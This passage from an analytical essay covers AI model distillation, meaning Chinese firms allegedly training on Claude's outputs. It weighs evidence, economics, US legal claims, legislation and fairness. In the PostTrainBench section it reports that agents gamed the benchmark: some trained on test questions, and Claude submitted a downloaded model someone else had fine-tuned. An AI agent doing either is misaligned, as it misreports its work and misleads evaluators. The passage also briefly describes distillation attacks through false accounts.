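Even so, the list can't explain the original R1, the model that made people ask how a Chinese company had caught up so cheaply. Commentators compared R1 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which isn't among DeepSeek's listed sources. The two listed sources that are certainly old enough to have been used for R1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did not write long reasoning traces like those that made R1 impressive. DeepSeek may have copied o1 or another model that the agencies left out. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's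 security researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

The list for Moonshot has a different problem. It includes GPT-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. Training on that model's answers isn't theft of a protected capability, and including it suggests the agencies listed every sign of distillation they could find without separating forbidden from permitted distillation.

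These mistakes are a reason to be careful with the advisory's stronger conclusions, since the agencies published little else that an outsider can check. They don't show that the campaigns never happened, and Anthropic's account doesn't depend on them.

### How much of China's progress copying explains

People on the American side disagree about how much copying has helped the Chinese companies. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, calls copying "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. The agencies' phrase, "critical core", is a stronger claim than either. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

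CNAS regards distillation as a serious threat but concedes that nobody has directly measured how much a developer gains from it. To measure this, researchers would have to train a Chinese company's model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without. They have neither the company's base model nor its training data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

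Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. CNAS points out that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Programming may be easier to copy, or Chinese developers with limited computing power may be concentrating on skills that customers will pay for.

The best available figures are for the volume of text. Nathan Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that this text, even if divided among the three companies, would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

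That overstates the difference. An equal three-way split would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set. The companies' shares were also far from equal. If every exchange was about the same length, DeepSeek got 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set, and MiniMax got 122 billion to 325 billion. Long coding sessions probably use more text than grading does, so the gap between the two companies may be wider.

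Even the largest of these amounts is small compared with a base model's training text. In its first stage of training, the smaller Olmo 3 was trained on about 15 times as much text as Lambert's upper estimate for all three campaigns together. But its fine-tuning used less than half as much text as MiniMax alone seems to have collected. Claude's answers can't have supplied a Chinese base model's general knowledge, though they could have supplied much of MiniMax's fine-tuning data. This is the arrangement Yudkowsky described, in which the imitator supplies its own base model.

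CNAS also argues that the companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if copying were not worthwhile. But even a modest improvement could make it worthwhile. Anthropic charges $50 per million tokens for Fable 5's output, which is more than most models cost. At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million, which a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model could reasonably pay.

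Statements from inside the industry are more suggestive. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also says a former ByteDance engineer seemed to confirm in an interview that copying was widespread. These statements are good evidence that Chinese developers copy, though weak on how much they gain from it.

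The gain may be smaller than one would expect from the volume of text. Lambert thinks that a developer's own reinforcement learning now matters more, and in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, practice alone helped a model as much as a Chinese teacher model did. Some of what a Chinese company gains from Claude's answers may likewise come from practice it could have arranged without Claude.

Chinese companies have had other help. Just Security reports that they rent computing power abroad, and that a senior American official believes DeepSeek trained a recent model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Shen reports online posts by AI experts who pointed to the lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled anything, some of whom highlighted K3's technical innovations. Copying has probably sped up the fine-tuning of several Chinese models, perhaps MiniMax's most of all. The claim that copying is the core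 of all six companies' development goes well beyond the evidence.

### Advantages besides the model

Yudkowsky's first exception was for companies with an advantage other than their models' capabilities. If near-copies really replaced the originals, leading companies without such an advantage would have to cut their prices to the copies' level. By mid-July 2026 they had not. Fortune gives these prices for a million tokens of output:

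| Model | Developer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | $0.87 |

Anthropic's list price was more than three times Moonshot's and 57 times DeepSeek's. A model that needs fewer tokens for the same task is cheaper to use than its list price suggests, but that is unlikely to explain a 57-fold difference. Customers were evidently willing to pay for something the cheaper models lacked.

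The prices don't show what that something was. It may just have been a better model that rivals had not yet matched, in which case Anthropic was benefiting from a temporary lead, like the company in the insurance example before the copy arrives. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and leading American models at about seven months since 2023. With the invented figures above, a seven-month lead would bring in $70 million and leave a profit of $20 million. The comparison is rough because the gap measures general ability, not how long anyone took to copy a particular product.

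Customers also divide their work between models. The delivery company DoorDash said publicly in July that it gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. A company like this can keep using an expensive model for tasks where mistakes are serious, so the leading developer loses only some of its income when a copy appears.

Computing power is the most obvious advantage that copying can't transfer. According to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent. A rival with a perfect copy of Claude's behaviour would still need enough chips to serve Claude's customers.

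Publishing the weights partly removes this obstacle, because companies with plenty of chips can then run the copy themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud services, according to CNAS. An American business can therefore use a Chinese model in an American data centre, so the original developer's advantage in computing matters less than one would expect from the national figures.

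Access to customers is another advantage, and it doesn't always favour the same side. Anthropic refuses to sell its product in China, so a Chinese copy takes no sales from it there. The copy takes sales in countries where both are available, but a bank there that already has a contract, a security review and several hundred trained staff may well stay with its supplier even if a rival's model scores slightly higher.

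Products that people use all day produce fresh data. A company with a programming tool can see which suggestions its users keep, which they delete and what they type instead. An imitator who buys the tool's answers sees only the suggestions. The tool's owner could use these corrections to train a better version every few weeks, and a rival would have to copy each new version to keep up. This advantage lasts only as long as customers keep using the product.

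Cursor built Composer 2 on an open model from Moonshot, which shows how far a company can get without the best base model. If Moonshot trained its models on answers from the leading American laboratories' models, as the agencies say, the copying may have hurt those laboratories. It would also have helped Cursor by giving it a better base model to specialise.

Imitation is less clearly profitable for the imitator. Moonshot's financial adviser put the company's annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million, while investors valued it at over $20 billion, roughly 100 times as much. Most of that value depends on future income, and other developers could copy Moonshot's models too.

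Investors seemed to recognise this when K3 came out. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that shares in Z.AI, which competes with Moonshot in cheap open-weight models, had fallen by almost 30 per cent. SoftBank, which traders often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell by 9 per cent, and Nvidia by 1.2 per cent. The company whose product K3 could most easily replace fell the most, though one day of trading proves little.

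So far the exception looks sound in principle, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the models themselves. The leading companies have advantages in chips, customers and usage data, but they also have better models. Nobody can tell how much those other advantages would be worth alone until a rival has offered an equally good model for a year or two.

### Fine-tuning by AI agents

A developer has less reason to copy a specialised model if it can make its own cheaply. *PostTrainBench*, a benchmark from researchers in Tübingen and at the company Thoughtful Lab, tests whether AI agents can do the technical work of specialising a model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that each agent receives a small base model and a target test, such as school mathematics or medical questions. The agent has 10 hours on one GPU to find data, choose a training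 method and produce the best model it can.

The base models averaged 7.5 per cent. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' own developers had fine-tuned. The agent closed about 36 per cent of the gap, which is a fairly good result given that the developers had far more time and computing. Progress was also quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only 9.9 per cent in September 2025. Both Claude models are now old, so current agents would probably do better.

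Some of the agents cheated by training on the test questions. In one case, Claude downloaded a model that someone else had fine-tuned and submitted it instead of training the base model. A company that leaves fine-tuning to agents would need to check where the results came from, or it could unknowingly use a rival's work.

Cheap fine-tuning helps much more with some specialisations than with others. An agent can write programming tasks and run the code to check the answers, so a developer that wants a better programming model may not need to question a competitor's model. But it can't work out on its own which news articles interest Bridgewater's investors, so a rival that wants that judgement still has to hire experts or copy their judgement.

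In the insurance example, suppose $40 million of the $50 million went on private data. Agents that cut the other $10 million to $1 million would shorten the break-even delay only from 5 months to 4.1. If the whole $50 million went on engineering that agents could do for $5 million, the delay would shrink to two weeks. Any other company with $5 million could then build the same product without looking at the first company's answers, so the first company would have to worry about all of these competitors and hardly at all about imitators.

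Agents also make copying cheaper, because they can write the questions, discard bad answers and run the training, work that once required engineers. I expect them to reduce copying where a program can check the answers, and to increase it where the only source of good answers is a company that has already paid for them. *PostTrainBench* tests only the first case.

### Who gains

Customers benefit first, because copies lower prices. An insurer that pays $15 instead of $50 for nearly the same output can afford to have a model read every claim, not just the large ones. It also takes on some risk, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards or miss rules that matter only occasionally.

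Customers can lose in the long run. A company that expects a copy after 3 months won't spend $50 million on the insurance model, and insurers will then have neither the original nor the copy. Just Security makes the same point about the leading laboratories, which spend billions on computing and hope to recover the money from subscriptions and API fees. The danger is greatest for specialisations that cost a lot to make, are easy to see in the model's answers and have no other source of income to support them.

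Open-weight developers gain a cheap source of training data but can't keep the resulting skills to themselves. Once one of them has trained a skill into its model and published the weights, every other developer can freely train on that model's answers, as CNAS notes about the Chinese companies. Open-weight developers compete mostly on price and speed, and a better free model can arrive quickly, as Z.AI's shareholders learned.

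Cloud providers do well either way, because they earn money from running whichever model a customer chooses and don't depend on any one developer staying ahead.

Small firms with private data may gain the most, provided they are careful about who can question their models. Harvey could start from K3 instead of spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model, and an agent may soon be able to handle much of the fine-tuning. As everything else gets cheaper, more of a product's value comes from records and judgements that only its owner has. A firm that uses its model only internally, as Bridgewater can, exposes none of that value to outsiders. A firm that sells answers to the public is as exposed to copying as the large laboratories are, and it lacks their chips and customers.

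## Contracts, trade secrets and government action

A firm without the large laboratories' chips and customers can still sue its imitators. Yudkowsky's third exception was for companies that sue and win, but no court appears to have ruled yet on the imitation of a language model. The day after Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against any of them. Anyone predicting the outcome of such a case has to reason from older disputes over things like telephone listings and insurance quotes.

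Suppose a software company sells the lease reviewer from the earlier examples. A rival opens an account in its own name, pays the normal price, asks the reviewer about 50,000 invented leases and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never sees a private file or bypasses a security measure. The software company could try four kinds of claim under American law.

### Terms of use

The company's best claim is for breach of contract. It has to show that the rival accepted terms forbidding this kind of training, trained on the answers anyway, and caused a loss by doing so. American courts generally enforce terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button. The company can prove the training more easily in a lawsuit than without one, because it can demand the rival's records and doesn't have to rely on a watermark.

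The loss is harder to prove. Suppose the lease reviewer earned $10 million a month before the copy appeared and $4 million a month for the nine months after, a drop of $54 million in total. If the rival could have built an equally good product four months later with its own lawyers, the breach caused only four months of that loss, or $24 million. If a better general model was about to replace both products, the loss from the breach was smaller still. The company could also ask a court to order the rival to stop selling the copy, which might be worth more than the money.

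The rival would probably argue that copyright law overrides the contract, and courts have disagreed about this. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a database of telephone listings at the consumer price and resold the listings online. A federal appeals court enforced the licence against him, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a similar claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google for displaying its transcriptions. A watermark that Genius had hidden in the apostrophes made the copying fairly clear, but the court considered the contract claim to be really a copyright claim, and Genius did not own the copyright in the songs.

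A promise not to train a competing model goes further than a promise not to copy text, which may help the lease company. The result could still depend on which court hears the case.

A contract also binds only the people who accept it. A developer who collects answers that customers have posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did, has usually made no agreement with the model's owner. Similarly, Martindale (2026) says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that technical defences may stop direct questioning but do little about the purchase of other people's conversations. The owner could sue a customer who sold their conversations in breach of the terms, but that customer may have much less money than the rival who bought them.

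### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone wrongfully obtained, used or disclosed the secret. Improper ways to obtain a secret include bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but the Act expressly excludes reverse engineering.

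The lease company's weights and training data could easily qualify as trade secrets, but the rival took only answers that the company sells to anyone who pays. The rival would say that it bought a product and worked out how to make another like it, which is close to the ordinary meaning of reverse engineering. It isn't settled whether a contract clause against reverse engineering changes this. European Union law is clearer, since it allows a valid contract to limit a buyer's freedom to study a product.

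The company's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute between sellers of life-insurance quotes. Compulife let the public look up individual quotes for free but kept the database behind them secret. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the whole collection could still be protected even though the public could see each quote. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated the secret.

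This is closer to an imitator asking a model about all 100,000 of a law firm's confidential case outcomes than to the rival in the lease example, which learned a skill from answers about invented leases and didn't reconstruct a database. The court also said that someone who looked up quotes by hand would probably not have used improper means. An API is built to answer automated questions, so the lease company would struggle to argue that using a program was improper in itself.

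A trade-secret claim over hidden reasoning traces is more promising, because developers encrypt them and imitators have to trick the model into revealing them. A contractor who leaked the rule about boilers would be easier to sue successfully than either kind of imitator, because the contractor had agreed to keep it secret.

### Copyright

To sue for copyright infringement, the company would need to own a copyright in the answers. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 when it refused protection for a picture that its owner said a machine had made by itself. Probably nobody, therefore, owns the copyright in a model's unedited answer. If a person did contribute enough to be an author, that person is more likely to be the customer than the developer. OpenAI's terms, for instance, have assigned to the user any rights OpenAI has in the output.

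The blogger dshr (2026), in *Distilling The Moat*, argues that copyright does not protect the models either, because a mechanical process produces them from the training text. The question is open, but it makes little difference here because an imitator doesn't copy the weights.

Text that a person wrote is an exception. If the lease reviewer repeats a lawyer's training memo word for word, the lawyer's employer may own that passage. The closest American ruling to an imitation case is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. In 2025, a judge decided that Ross had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters' case summaries. He rejected Ross's defence of *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission, partly because Ross was building a competitor. Ross appealed. The ruling doesn't cover most imitation, because human editors had written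 the summaries and Ross's tool was not a language model.

### False accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had searched a number-plate database for money. He had misused the database, but he had not broken this law because his job entitled him to use it. The rival in the lease example likewise had permission to ask questions, so asking them for a bad purpose did not break this law.

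The legal position changes if the company bans the rival and the rival comes back under 50 invented names. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may break this Act and may also be wire fraud, which prosecutors can charge. Selling such credentials may also be a crime. An owner who sues under the Act must show at least $5,000 of certain kinds of loss in a year, which a large company could easily spend on investigating the accounts.

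LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ shows that these claims can have different outcomes. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ's automated copying of public profiles probably did not break the computer-access law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through this copying and through its contractors' use of false profiles. The case ended when hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

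Winning a lawsuit against someone abroad may achieve little. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, which customers had used to make fake sexual images. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS notes that such services often operate from places with weak enforcement and can start again under another name.

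The table compares the rival in the lease example with two other imitators. The ratings are rough because no court has ruled on any of these situations involving a language model.

| Claim | Pays under its own name | Returns under false names after a ban | Collects answers posted by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | Fairly strong, but the loss is hard to prove | Fairly strong if the owner can identify and reach the imitator | Usually none |
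| Trade secrets | Weak | Stronger, because misrepresentation is an improper means | Weak, because the answers are public |
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Computer access | Weak | Strong | Usually none |

Even a successful claim may come too late to prevent the free copies that Yudkowsky predicted. Some developers already publish their models' weights, and a judgment against the developer would not remove the copies others had already downloaded. A contract claim would also not normally apply to an American cloud company that hosts such a model. A trade-secret claim might, if the company knew how the developer had obtained the secret, but that claim is much weaker to begin with.

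### Antitrust law and bans on competing models

The rival could respond that the ban is unlawful. American antitrust law has no special rule for clauses against competing models, and no court seems to have decided whether an AI developer may use one. A court would probably apply the *rule of reason*, comparing the restriction's harm to competition with the reasons for it. The rival would normally have to show that the company has real power in some market.

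A clause that forbids only training on the company's answers would probably pass this test, because the rival can still hire lawyers, generate its own examples or question an open-weight model whose licence allows it. A clause that forbids customers to use the service for any competing product is harder to defend. It could stop a programmer from using a coding assistant to write an ordinary database for a competing assistant, even though no answers would be used for training.

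California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has its own law against contracts that restrain people from doing business. The state's supreme court decided in 2020 that restraints between businesses also require a rule-of-reason analysis, so the law does not automatically void these clauses. In the European Union, a dominant developer might have to show that its clause was not an abuse of its dominance.

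The risk grows if the leading developers act together. Each can refuse to let rivals train on its answers, but an agreement among all of them to refuse the same customers would look much more like a cartel. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that members of the Frontier Model Forum share little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The article argues that exchanging narrow security information, such as signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably be lawful, and recommends that the government confirm this, as it did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

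### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4. In it, the office accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, but named no company, according to Defense One (2026). The office promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

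The Next Web describes the memorandum as a non-binding policy statement that came with no sanctions. Asia Times quotes the memorandum's admission that copies made this way do not match the original's full performance. Later official statements tended to leave this out.

Just Security reports that the next day, the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, President Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum directed the military and intelligence agencies, among other things, to protect leading models from Chinese distillation.

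### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Two Republican members of the House, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced a bill on 15 April that would go further. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, would require the government to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. Officials would then vote on whether to add those responsible for new attacks to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. The president could also freeze their American property.

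The bill defines an attack broadly. The definition covers extracting a closed model's capabilities by using false credentials, bypassing access controls, or merely breaking terms that forbid training on the model's answers. If the rival in the lease example were a French start-up, it could therefore be put on a public list of attackers and face sanctions, even if it had used its real name. An American rival that did the same would not be covered, because the bill applies only to foreign persons.

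The government could infer the purpose of the questions from evidence such as how many there were, how narrowly they focused on one skill, and how closely their timing matched another model's development schedule. This inference is reasonable when thousands of linked accounts all ask about one skill. It is riskier when the questions come from a single customer, because a company testing a model before buying it might also ask thousands of similar questions.

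何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports objections to basing federal sanctions on private terms of service, because each company writes its own and can change them at any time. Critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The impossible dates in September's joint advisory are a good reason to publish one. As introduced, the bill would bar the State Department from including a developer's confidential information in the published list without permission, so outsiders might see little of the evidence against a listed company.

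The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports a narrower version of the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026). It considers existing computer-access and trade-secret law "likely not enough" against large state-linked campaigns, but worries that the bill could discourage legitimate research.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Huizenga also tried to attach the text to a larger bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed the measure by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In October, members of both parties proposed another bill to develop federal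 guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

### Sanctions, chips and China's response

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government could punish imitators without a new law, but by mid-October had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Listing a developer might not stop the copying. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat API answers as a controlled export, so an American company might still be free to answer a listed company's questions. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to forbid such services directly.

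Those powers could also hurt American companies. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on its open models. Harvey and Cognition, for example, would have to find out whether they could keep using Kimi K3.

The most important recent measure is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It uses licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI missed its planned November release date for a new flagship model, and one source blamed the delay partly on better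 safeguards against distillation.

These accounts come from unnamed people, and Z.AI did release a smaller improved model that month. But if the accounts are right, American developers' technical defences have already slowed a competitor, which no lawsuit is known to have done.

China has threatened to retaliate. China Daily reported a warning to the US in July in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), and two months later the commerce ministry promised countermeasures. In earlier disputes China has restricted rare earth exports and put American companies on its own blacklist, so the threat is credible even without details.

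### Whether imitation is unfair

Huizenga calls distillation "theft of U.S. intellectual property" in WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. Supporters of this view note that developers spend money on research and ratings that an imitator does not. One sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

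Critics reply that these developers built their own models from other people's work. Lichtenberg reports that many commentators mocked Anthropic's complaint because the company had agreed five months earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Developers have also learned from one another. According to a report that dshr quotes, Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. He answered "Partly" after calling this a general practice among AI companies.

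The settlement is an inexact parallel, because the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies of them was not. Reddit's lawsuit is a closer comparison. Reddit accuses Anthropic of collecting its users' posts in breach of its user agreement, and Anthropic would have to make much the same argument against a rival that trained on Claude's answers. If training on a lawfully bought book is fair without the author's consent, training on a lawfully bought answer is hard to call theft. It can still break the terms the buyer agreed to, and lying about one's identity to get the answers is harder to excuse.

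Critics also fear that bans would protect the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI's terms were one reason the Stanford group could not offer Alpaca commercially. A start-up that is not allowed to learn from the best models has to pay for expert ratings, which the leaders can afford more easily. Almost 200 Silicon Valley companies asked the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to a report quoted beneath dshr's post. But weak protection also hurts small firms, such as the lease company.

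Copying also raises security concerns, whoever deserves the profits. The Center for Data Innovation warns that copied skills could support foreign military and intelligence work, and that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. CNAS says that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek's models. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies found in an early test, also quoted beneath dshr's post, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in simulations. However, a developer can also leave safeguards out of a model it trained entirely by itself. Stopping imitation might delay such a model but would not make it safer.

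Legislators could protect specialised models from copying for a limited time instead of leaving protection to contracts. Boat hulls provide a precedent. Florida forbade builders to make moulds from a competitor's finished boat to copy its hull, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1989 because it conflicted with federal patent policy. In 1998 Congress gave original hull designs ten years of protection. Ten years would be far too long for a language model, but even six months might let a company recover much of what it had spent on experts.
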